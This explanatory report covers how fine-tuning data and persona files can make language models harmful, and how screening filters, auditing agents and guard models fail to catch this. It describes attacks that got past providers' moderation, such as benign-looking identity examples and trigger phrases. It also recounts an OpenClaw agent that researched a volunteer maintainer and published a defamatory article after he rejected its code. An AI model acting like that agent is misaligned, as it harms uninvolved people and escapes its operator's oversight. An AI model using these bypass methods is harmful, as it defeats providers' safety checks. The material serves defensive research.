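The earlier formula for expected harm used h(r, s), the harm a model would do in situation s while playing role r. These studies show that the harm also depends on the model m, the installation method i and the number of rounds t that have passed, so the formula needs h(r, s, m, i, t). A filter that scores only the text accounts only for r. Suppose an operator wants to block any persona that gives unsafe answers to more than 20% of the harmful prompts in *Persona Non Grata*. The conscientious, agreeable and calm persona should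 pass on Llama, where it scored 14.7%, and fail on Gemma, where it scored 47.8%. With the five example exchanges added, it should pass on Gemma too. A single score for the description can't give all three results at any threshold.

Such a score could still help an operator decide which written personas to test first, because the models largely agreed on the ranking. The operator would then have to run the tests on the model that will play the persona, with the same examples and settings, and repeat them well into a conversation.

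## Training examples that change what a model says it is

A company that wanted a model to write like Rex could train it on fifty of his letters instead of describing him in the system prompt. Several providers sell this as a service called fine-tuning. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them. The examples can teach the model a skill or a house style, but also an identity.

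An example usually has a system prompt s, a user's message u and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Training makes the supplied answers more probable by minimising

the sum, over all examples i, of −log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

All the examples act on the same model, and they can change how it answers requests that appear nowhere in the file.

### Screening one example at a time

Providers check the file before training. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call the common method "pointwise", because it judges each example separately. They quote OpenAI's rule, which rejects a file that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". In symbols, the provider rejects the file when

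(number of examples with a score of at least τ) > k

where τ is the threshold for one example and k is the number of violations that the provider tolerates. If every example scores below τ, the count is zero and the file passes, whatever the examples do to the model together. Davies and colleagues argue that this limit is fundamental, so better scoring of single examples won't remove it.

Microsoft also screens the data before training. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the training job fails if the file contains violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm above a set severity.

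### Ten examples from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote ten training examples about the model's identity. None contained an explicitly harmful request or answer, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on the ten examples, then sent each model 330 requests that broke Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

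| Passes through the ten examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

These figures measure model behaviour. Every test, including those in the top row, used the same role specification as the training examples. Before training, that specification was too weak to undo the models' safeguards and often triggered them, so the change in behaviour came from the examples.

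Moderation tools at the time were weak even at detecting open harm. When Qi and colleagues ran them on 100 explicitly harmful instructions, OpenAI's tool flagged only 17. GPT-4, working from the usage policy, flagged all 100 when it saw them with their answers, but it flagged none of the ten identity examples. Using a more capable model with the same list of prohibited content therefore did not help detect these.

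### An objection with no category

The ten examples amount to a standing permission, so a screen that looks for a harmful request has none to find.

Qi and colleagues didn't ask human readers to review the ten examples, but whether a careful reader would have objected probably depends on the reader's instructions. Someone told to mark harmful requests would correctly pass all ten, but someone asked whether a provider should train a model on them would have good reason to object. A bank would likewise object to a staff manual that told cashiers never to question a customer, because the rule would make fraud easier even if the manual never mentioned it.

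A category-based filter has no category for this objection, because the ten examples contain none of the content it lists. Research on defences can have the same gap. *Antibody* (2026), for instance, defines a harmful training example as a harmful prompt with an answer that complies.

A provider could add a filter category for text that tells a model to stop judging requests, but customers often pay for fine-tuning because they want a more obedient model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists correcting failures to follow instructions among the method's best uses. To tell a more reliable assistant from a dangerous one, a reviewer would want to know how the trained model responds to a harmful request, and the training file doesn't contain that information.

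### How an auditing agent works

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, proposed getting that information by experiment. Their auditing agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates a training job before the customer can use the result. It has access to the training file, the original model and the newly trained one, and it can use these tools in any order:

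- It can open individual examples in the file.
- It can request a summary of the whole file, which other models prepare in chunks of 100 examples.
- It can send the same system prompt and question to both models and compare their answers.
- It can run a benchmark of harmful requests, the one that Qi and colleagues built, on either model.
- It can tailor that benchmark to the file, for example by adding the system prompt from the training examples.
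- It can write and run short programs, mainly to encode questions and decode answers.

The agent typically reads some examples, guesses what they teach, and tests the guess on the models. It then writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which to block a job.

Tailoring safety tests matters because a trained model may misbehave only under particular conditions. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests but 63.3% of requests that included a trigger phrase, so an ordinary safety test without the phrase would have found little wrong with it.

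Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless training jobs, all run on OpenAI's service. One attack reproduced the ten identity examples, and another hid them among 990 ordinary ones. Others used coded language, trigger phrases or insecure computer code. All eight attacks got past the service's defences at the time.

The researchers also ran the attack files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged no examples in most of them. The two files with the most flags were built from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset in which the tool flags 10.75% of examples. One flagged example mused about death. In the file that hid the identity examples, the tool flagged only the harmless material around them. HelpSteer was also one of the five harmless jobs, and a provider that counted flags would have been more suspicious of it than of most of the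 attacks.

### Detection and false positives

The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent detected the attack, at two false-positive rates.

| What the agent could use | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
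| Ordinary benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and ordinary benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The hardest one to detect trained a model on lists of numbers produced by a misaligned model, and those lists gave almost no clue to the attack's purpose.

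The 1% column is fragile because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. One or two unusually high scores can raise the threshold enough to eliminate most of the detections. This probably explains why detection seems to fall to 4.2% when summaries are added and recover when programs are added. At 5%, the last four rows are nearly equal, and the tailored benchmark has no advantage over the ordinary one. The 100 audits also covered only five datasets, which is a narrow basis for predicting false alarms among real customers.

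Much of the agent's success came from reading the file. Across all thresholds, the agent with only the file ranked attacks above harmless jobs slightly better than the agent with every tool (AUROC 0.85 against 0.81). Access to the models helped most when the provider could tolerate very few false positives. With none allowed, the agent detected 18.1% of attacks using the file alone and 45.3% using the file, questions and tailored benchmark together.

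### The identity examples under audit

One published audit of the identity examples shows what the models add. The agent read the file, suspected that the training had made the model ignore its safety rules in the new role, and ran the benchmark to find out. It reported these shares of harmful answers:

| | With the role specification | With an ordinary system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
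| Trained model | 84% | 10% |

A filter that read the role specification would have to guess the role's effect, and the right guess for the original model is that the role does no harm. The trained model looks only somewhat worse than the original with an ordinary system prompt. The agent found the 84% result by testing the role from the file on the trained model, and the original model's 0% result showed that the training was responsible. The agent gave the job a risk score of 9.

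The agent and GPT-4 reached opposite verdicts on much the same text. They are different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but they also had different tasks. GPT-4 checked whether the examples broke a policy, while the agent assessed what kind of model they would produce.

### When a false alarm is partly right

Some of the agent's false positives were plain mistakes. It gave high scores to a harmless set of questions about proteins and disease because it mistook the material for false medical information.

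Others are harder to call mistakes. Egler and colleagues counted training on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, as harmless. But the agent got the Alpaca-trained model to list ways of destroying property, which the original model had refused to do. Qi and colleagues found the same kind of damage in 2023, when one pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Egler and colleagues labeled each job by the customer's intention, while the agent mostly measures how training changed the model. A provider might reasonably want a warning about both deliberate and accidental harm, though it would treat the two customers differently.

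Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can elicit harmful answers from a sound model, so a more capable agent could also raise more false alarms.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 training jobs a month and five are attacks. At the reported rates, the agent would catch about three of the attacks, miss the other two, and stop about ten harmless jobs. A person could review those thirteen files each month, whereas a filter on a busy chat service would produce too many false alarms to review.

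An audit by an agent that could only inspect the file and question the models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the training itself cost $120 on average. That version detected only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the fuller versions cost more. Egler and colleagues had another agent read ten such audits before doing its own investigation, which raised detection with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, presumably for a little over $10 a job.

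### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get a trained model to describe what it had learned. They gave hundreds of copies of a Llama model known behaviours, including 100 harmful roles and 100 harmless ones. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. It can also be attached to new models trained from the same original.

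On nine models secretly trained to answer harmful requests in code, the method identified the behaviour 57.8% of the time without access to the training file. It had five guesses per model, so this figure isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%. The adapter also made false reports. In a test for models that hide their abilities, it described such behaviour in 33.0% of answers from models that had it and in 15.8% from models that didn't. Shenoy and colleagues did not report a test on identity examples.

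Another result bears on how widely a provider has to test. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed an approximate rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be about 54%.

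The rule predicted flattery well in models that weren't used to calculate it, but was less accurate for unsafe advice. A provider could use it to decide where to look, but would still have to test the model. The rule may not apply to the identity examples, because Mukherjee and colleagues trained on answers that already showed the bad behaviour.

### What providers do now

OpenAI's and Microsoft's current guides both describe a test of the trained model and a threshold for blocking it. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training data.

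Testing the model avoids part of the category problem. "Obeys without judgement" is not one of the 13 categories, but a model that does so should give answers that fall into several of them. But the test works only if it elicits the behaviour, and neither guide specifies whether the test uses the system prompt from the customer's file. For the identity examples, the result was either 84% or 10%, depending on that choice.

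Outsiders know little about how strict the checks are. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reported that OpenAI rejected a file even though its public moderation tool had passed almost every example. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer reported that a model failed the final test after training on a dataset that had passed before, and a reply said that OpenAI had since released a fix. These are single complaints, but they suggest that the public tool does not reliably predict the results of the provider's own screening.

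OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still offers fine-tuning for Gemini, and Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) promotes it as a way to change how a model behaves. These companies' checks do not apply to open models that people train on their own hardware.

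## The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer

Anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can give it a new character by editing a text file, without training it. In February 2026, an agent with such a file published a personal attack on a stranger who had rejected its code.

The agent went by MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working on a computer for days and wakes it at set intervals, so nobody has to type each instruction. The maintainer it attacked was Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

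### The rejected code

The agent submitted its code on 10 February, according to NDTV. It had replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places and measured a 36% time saving. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib's maintainers want a human who understands the code behind every contribution, and they had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that he had found the speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken. The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

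DeepakNess estimates in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that about 30 minutes after the rejection, the agent posted a link to an article it had written about Shambaugh. The article was about 1,100 words long. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's record and accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a smaller speed-up of his own. It claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It had also searched the internet for personal information about him, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact.

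The agent then published a log of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", the log lists writing the article, publishing it and linking to it from the closed submission. Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and its plans include documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

Soon afterwards the agent apologised in the discussion of its code and in a separate post. But it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to the agent's article rather than his account of events.

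### The operator's account

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously after six days. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, schedule its own reminders, and keep a blog so they could follow its work without getting messages.

The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and says they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally. As Shambaugh reproduces it, the statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it are denials, so a "not" is probably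 missing.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh thought it was half-hearted. The operator also didn't explain why they left the agent running for those six days.

### The file that defined the agent

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and adds it to the system prompt when a session starts. The file is a role specification, but an unusual one, because the agent can edit it unless the operator prevents this. The standard version ends with a note to the agent that the file is "yours to evolve".

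The operator published Rathbun's file, which begins by describing the agent as "a scientific programming God". It then gives instructions to have strong opinions, be resourceful, keep answers short and support free speech. The line "Don't stand down" comes with advice not to give in to bullying by humans or AI. A later section, titled "The Only Real Rule", reads in full: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

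The attack on Shambaugh seems to break that rule. But the rule works only if the model recognises its own conduct as bad, and the rest of the file makes this less likely. "Don't stand down" applies when the agent is right, and the agent decides whether it is. In the log, the rejection is described as discrimination. People who believe they are standing up to a bully seldom think they are behaving badly themselves, and a model trained on their writing may continue in the same way.

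OpenClaw's default file is milder. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, reprint the version they used that April. It also includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, but it adds instructions to be careful with anything public, to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and to remember that the agent is a guest in someone's life. Rathbun's file omits these three cautions and keeps only the one about privacy. The current default, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, still includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody requested.

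A rewrite may have removed the missing instructions. OpenClaw's guide for users who find their agent bland includes a prompt that tells the agent to revise its own SOUL.md. Six of the prompt's eight instructions match lines in Rathbun's file almost word for word, including those on brevity, humour and swearing. Another tells the agent to delete every rule that "sounds corporate", which could easily include a rule about asking before posting in public. The match doesn't prove that the operator used this prompt, since the guide may be newer than the file, or both may share a source.

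The guide recommends keeping operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md, whose default version tells the agent to ask before posting publicly. If Rathbun had that rule, the operator's habit of answering "dont ask me" would have undermined it.

### What a filter could object to

Nobody appears to have published the result of running a guard model on Rathbun's file. The table therefore gives a reader's judgement of the file's main lines, using the kinds of harm that guard models usually list.

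| Line or instruction | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| "a scientific programming God" | None. Flattering an agent is not a category of harm. |
| Have strong opinions | None. The default file has a similar line. |
| "Don't stand down" | None. Resisting bullies is ordinary advice. |
| "Call things out" | None. The line goes on to prefer charm to cruelty. |
| Swear when it fits | A toxicity classifier might react to the examples. |
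| "Champion Free Speech" | None. |
| "Don't be an asshole" | The swear word, in a rule against bad conduct. |
| "Everything else is fair game" | A broad permission, but it names no harmful act. |
| The agent may edit the file | None. The default file has the same line. |

A filter that flagged the swearing would catch this file only by accident. It would also flag many users who had followed OpenClaw's guide. If the operator had removed the swear words, the agent would still have had the same pride and the same advice not to back down.

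Checks made for agent files may not help either. Hermes, another agent program that uses a SOUL.md file, scans it for patterns of prompt injection (text planted to take control of a model), according to Nous Research. Rathbun's file contains no such text. Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, only plain English about who the agent was and what it believed.

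The line most open to objection is "Everything else is fair game", which is close to a standing permission. A strict reader might ask the operator what "everything else" covers. But the line follows two prohibitions, and plenty of people would use it loosely to describe a relaxed workplace.

Taken as a whole, the file is a disposition. It gives the agent pride and a reluctance to back down, and these traits led to harm, if they did, only because several other things were in place. Someone had to reject the agent's code. The agent needed a way to publish, which it had because the operator had told it to run a blog. And nobody was reading its posts before they appeared. The probability of a published attack is the product of three others:

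P(published attack) = P(rejection) × P(agent writes an attack, given a rejection) × P(nobody stops it, given an attack)

Suppose one submission in ten meets a rejection like Shambaugh's, the agent answers one such rejection in 50 with an attack, and the operator never reads its posts. One submission in 500 then leads to a published attack. If the operator reads the posts and stops 95% of attacks, the figure falls to one in 10,000 with the same SOUL.md. A filter that screens this file gets evidence mainly about how likely the agent is to answer a rejection with an attack. It can't be used to determine how strangers will respond to the agent's work or whether anyone is monitoring the agent.

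Human readers would also have struggled to predict the attack. Many would have expected a rude comment from this agent, but few would have expected it to research a volunteer's past and write an article about his insecurities.

### Whether the file caused the attack

The file matters less if a person ordered the attack. Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave odds for each:

- The agent acted on its own (75%). It worked for 59 hours without a break, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. It researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts read like a model's writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and even a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll.
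- The operator directed or approved the attack (20%). The operator is anonymous and may have invented the file. There are no logs apart from the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator could have sent instructions at any time, and may have wanted attention. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects outsiders.
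- A human posed as an agent (5%). No agent was known to have made this kind of attack before. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

Much of the evidence for the first explanation counts against the third but not the second. The speed, style and long hours all suggest that a model wrote the article, but a model would write just as fast if its operator had told it to. Willison (2026), writing the day after the attack, thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do, but pointed out that it is very easy to prompt an agent into such behaviour.

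Choosing between the first two explanations depends largely on trusting the operator, who has an incentive to play down their part. The agent wrote that its operator had given it guidance only after the attack, but in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on what it wrote. The lack of an obvious motive is better evidence, because nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a small speed-up would become news. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable personal estimate, but it also requires trusting the operator.

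Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the file. The operator may have made it combative from the start, or the agent may have changed it gradually. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent edited or added others.

The evidence on authorship is mixed too. Some lines have mistakes typical of a person, such as "Your a scientific programming God" and a misspelling of "amendment" in the line on free speech. Yet the operator doesn't know when the free speech line or "Don't stand down" entered the file. Shambaugh takes the polished style of other lines as a sign that the agent wrote them. That argument is weaker because many of those lines match the prompt in OpenClaw's guide. If an agent put them in the file, it might have been following a user's instructions rather than drifting towards them by itself.

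A filter that checks SOUL.md only when the operator installs it would also miss any changes the agent later makes to the file, even though those changes would shape the agent's conduct. Rathbun's file includes an instruction to inform the user of any change, but that safeguard depends on the agent complying and the user paying attention.

The model is also unknown, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The choice of model matters because *Persona Non Grata* found that the same written persona can be much riskier on one model than on another.

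Once we know about the attack, it is also easy to find an explanation for it in the file. Before the operator published the file, Shambaugh had worked out how OpenClaw's default lines about being helpful, opinionated and resourceful might lead an agent to the same attack. An opinionated and resourceful agent could respond to a rejection by publishing an indignant article. If the default file can explain the attack as well as Rathbun's can, the explanation doesn't show that "Don't stand down" made any difference. The combative lines plausibly made the attack more likely, but nobody has shown that they did.

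### An experiment with thirteen agents

Wilson and colleagues measured how much these files change agents' behavior in general. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post and comment in communities. A scheduler woke each agent every 20 minutes for a week, which gave about 400 sessions per agent.

One agent was a control with default files, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other twelve each differed from it in one respect:

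- Four had a different SOUL.md. Contrarian challenged popular opinions, Explainer gave full and friendly answers, Mirror matched the tone of whoever it was talking to, and Oracle spoke rarely and cryptically.
- Four ran on a different model: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus.
- Four had extra rules in AGENTS.md. These gave the agent either full freedom to post or a list of cautions, and either allowed or forbade it to keep a memory between sessions.

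The researchers counted words, questions and hedges such as "maybe". They also counted phrases that signal disagreement, such as "I disagree" and "However", and divided the total by the number of sentences. The table shows the lowest and highest average in each group.

| What the researchers changed | Words per message | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities the agent posted in |
|---|---|---|---|
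| Nothing (control) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, had the largest effect on style. Explainer's messages were 28 times as long as Oracle's, and Contrarian used disagreement phrases three times as often as the control. Changing the model can also make an agent more argumentative. With the default SOUL.md, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used disagreement phrases almost twice as often as the control.

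These figures overstate what a disposition can do, because the files included instructions for much of the behaviour that the researchers measured. Oracle's instructions were never to ask questions and to prefer one sentence to a paragraph, and it asked no questions and averaged nine words. Contrarian's file included an instruction to disagree. Rathbun's file never mentioned researching people or writing articles about them, so any effect the file had on that behaviour would have to be much less direct.

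The groups are also hard to compare because the scheduler's message differed between them. For the control and the four personality agents, it included an instruction to engage according to their SOUL.md. The AGENTS.md group's message referred to its operating rules instead, and the model group's message mentioned neither file. All four agents with extra rules disagreed less than the control, whether the rules gave them more freedom or less. The different message might explain that, but a change in freedom can't easily do so. Each setting also had only one agent, so the study didn't measure how much two agents with identical files would differ.

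Cautious instructions may not be enough to make an agent cautious. An agent called Ghost, which had no memory, was told to avoid joining new communities without careful thought, yet it posted in 11, more than any other agent. Sentinel, which had the same cautions and a working memory, posted in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost couldn't form habits without a memory, though the gap may be due to chance because there was only one agent of each kind.

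The study measured style, not harm. Contrarian is the closest of the thirteen to Rathbun, since its file had instructions to be confident and indifferent to pushback, but the file also had instructions to criticise ideas and never attack anyone personally. The researchers didn't report whether it obeyed. They also denied every agent permission to edit its SOUL.md, citing the Rathbun case, so the experiment didn't measure how far such files drift.

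Researchers could test the file's effect directly by giving agents either Rathbun's file or the default, rejecting their code many times in the same words, and counting the personal attacks. Running this test on several models would show how much of the difference in attacks came from the file, and using a private copy of the website would protect real maintainers.

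## What a filter would have to model, and which repairs have been tested

Running the same agent with Rathbun's file and with the default would show how much harm the file adds. A filter that screens role specifications has to estimate this added harm before the agent starts work.

### The harm that a role adds

In the earlier formula for expected harm, a filter can treat each likely request s as a situation. Let h(r, s) be the probability that this particular model, playing role r, answers request s with something harmful. Models also do some harm when they have no role, so the filter has to subtract a baseline:

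added harm of r = [sum over s of P(s) × h(r, s)] − [sum over s of P(s) × h(no role, s)]

Suppose letters to people in arrears make up 10% of the requests that reach Rex. Without the role, 1% of the model's responses are harmful, whatever the request. The role raises this to 30% for arrears letters and leaves it at 1% for everything else:

- With Rex: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1% = 3.9%
- Without Rex: 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 1% = 1%

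Rex therefore adds 2.9 harmful responses per 100 requests. The total would be about 1.3% if arrears letters were 1% of the traffic, and 15.5% if they were half of it. The description of Rex is the same in all three cases, so a filter can't determine which figure is right from the text alone.

Subtracting the baseline excludes harm that the model would produce without the Rex persona. The result can be negative, as it might be for a kindly debt adviser. The formula counts a rude letter and a blackmail letter equally, but an operator could weight each harm by its severity.

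To estimate these numbers, a filter would need five kinds of information:

- Who is speaking, and with what authority. Models learn to give a system prompt more weight than a web page they are summarising, so the same description can have different effects in the two places.
- What act the text performs. "You are Rex" appoints the model to a role. A novelist who sends in a chapter about Rex for proofreading appoints nobody, and the harm should stay at the baseline.
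- What such a character does in likely situations. This takes some knowledge of debt collectors and of how this model tends to play them.
- Who is affected. A threat can frighten Mrs Lee but not a debtor in a detective game. Karne and Balaji reach a similar conclusion about robots, whose guards may need to consider what an action will do and to whom.
- How the role and later requests combine. Rex's role adds 29 percentage points of risk to an arrears letter and none to a recipe, so a filter can't score the role and the request separately and add the results.

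### How well models recover indirect meaning

A filter built on a language model could infer some of this information from the text if the model understood what people mean by it. Models now understand intended meaning well when the hint is strong. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a picture, a remark and four possible meanings. On the English items, Gemini 3 chose the right meaning 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 82%.

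The items came in three grades, for example "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" and "The air feels stuffy". The three commercial models together scored 91%, 98% and 64% respectively. The last kind of remark doesn't mention the act the speaker wants, and neither does "always gets paid". There were only 45 English items. Gemini 3 still scored 80% when the researchers swapped the pictures around, so it could work out many of the answers from the remark and the answer options.

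Models recognise implied meaning less reliably in real conversation than in invented examples. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise implicatures. The strongest, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, did as well as people when a word like "some" implied "not all", and when a news article left a causal link unstated. On the looser hints in natural conversation, models struggled to beat random guessing. Models also often gave the right answer without seeing the context or the remark, apparently because the implied belief was plausible anyway. A guard with the same tendency might judge Rex by what it has learned about debt collectors in general, regardless of the rest of his description.

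Models were also worse than people at noticing when a speaker cancels an implicature, especially in natural conversation. In a role specification, a careful operator might write, "Rex always gets paid, but he never frightens anyone." A filter that missed the cancellation in the second half would flag a description that the operator had already made safer.

Naming the type of speech act is easier, at least for broad types. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a model and a researcher labelled the same 85 sentences. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for five broad classes and 0.53 for 51 narrow ones. But the broad scheme replaced Searle's declarations, which include appointments such as "You are Rex", with a class called "other", so the result doesn't show whether a model can recognise such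 an appointment.

The same words can perform different acts in different contexts. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the intended act. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, got 72% of the multiple-choice items right, and no model did as well as people. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, so the scores probably understate what a filter built today could do.

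Understanding a harmful request and handling it safely are separate abilities. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) tested six models on the same ambiguous requests, written at three levels of explicitness. The models worked out what was being asked more often in the clearest version than in the vaguest, by 15 to 41 percentage points. How often they gave harmful help showed no common pattern across the models.

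The model that plays the role can miss a hint too. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, rephrased ordinary email tasks as hints and checked that each version still conveyed the same request. GPT-5.6-terra's score fell by 3.2 percentage points on questions about an email archive, 10.7 on office tasks and 22.4 on conversations that required tool use. On the last two, the agents mostly left out actions the user wanted and seldom took wrong ones.

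These tasks were harmless and involved no filter, but the result affects h(r, s). A model that misses the hint in Rex's description will write Mrs Lee a harmless letter, and a filter that is better at reading hints would overestimate the danger. If the operator upgrades the model, the new one might take the hint, making the same role specification more harmful without anyone editing it.

### Training guards to look past the wording

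One simple way to help a model understand implied meaning is to explain pragmatic theories in its prompt. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested this on small open models, using summaries of theories including Grice's. The best of these prompts raised accuracy on indirect speech from 80% to 90% in one model and from 78% to 90% in another, but did not improve it in a third.

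Making the implied meaning explicit can also improve a model's replies. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that people rated replies as more relevant and of better quality when the models had been prompted to consider what the user was implying. These ratings measure helpfulness, not whether a guard's verdicts are correct, but a recent method of training guards uses the same idea.

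Ferrao and colleagues trained guards to write a sentence about what the user wants before deciding whether the prompt is harmful. They used the prompts that people had relabelled, each of which also had a human description of the user's intent. Their best version learned by trial and error from a reward with four parts:

reward = format × verdict × length × intent

The intent part measured how closely the guard's sentence matched the human one. Because the parts were multiplied, a guard that gave the wrong verdict scored zero, however well it described the user.

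The researchers compared guards by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful prompts caught. Averaged over five benchmarks, their best guard scored 0.836, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for the best existing guard. A guard trained the same way but without the length and intent rewards scored 0.818. The gains are modest, but they came from only 1,275 prompts, and the guard took about 25 milliseconds per prompt.

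A simpler version of the method often missed harmful prompts because its description of the user's intent repeated the prompt's cover story. It also flagged some harmless prompts after describing their aim correctly, apparently because they contained alarming words. About 30% of the simpler version's errors remained with all three of the more advanced methods checked.

Having the guard state the intent would help with an implied request, where someone wants a particular harmful thing. It would help less with Rex, because Rex's 3.9% doesn't depend on what the operator intends. A guard could accurately write, "The operator wants letters that persuade people to pay their debts", and still pass the description. A guard for role specifications should instead predict what the model will do and who will be harmed, but Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts.

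Karne tried a different remedy for guards that react to blunt wording, training Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of each harmful request, all labelled unsafe. The guard caught 24% of the requests that Gemma 4 would answer before this training and 98% after it. Training on the same data without the three-way rewordings raised the figure only to 42%.

The retrained guard also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing. Adding more harmless requests that contained alarming words, and changing the training objective, halved the remaining false alarms. The final guard caught 89%. When Karne added harmless benchmark prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety and so lost all its gains on unfamiliar tests.

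A guard for personas could go wrong in the same way. If its trainers added hundreds of harmless fictional murderers to the training data, it might learn that anything resembling fiction is safe. Karne's results suggest writing mild and lurid versions of each character, whether or not the character causes harm. People can't reliably tell from a description which characters are dangerous, so trainers would have to label them by testing what models do with them.

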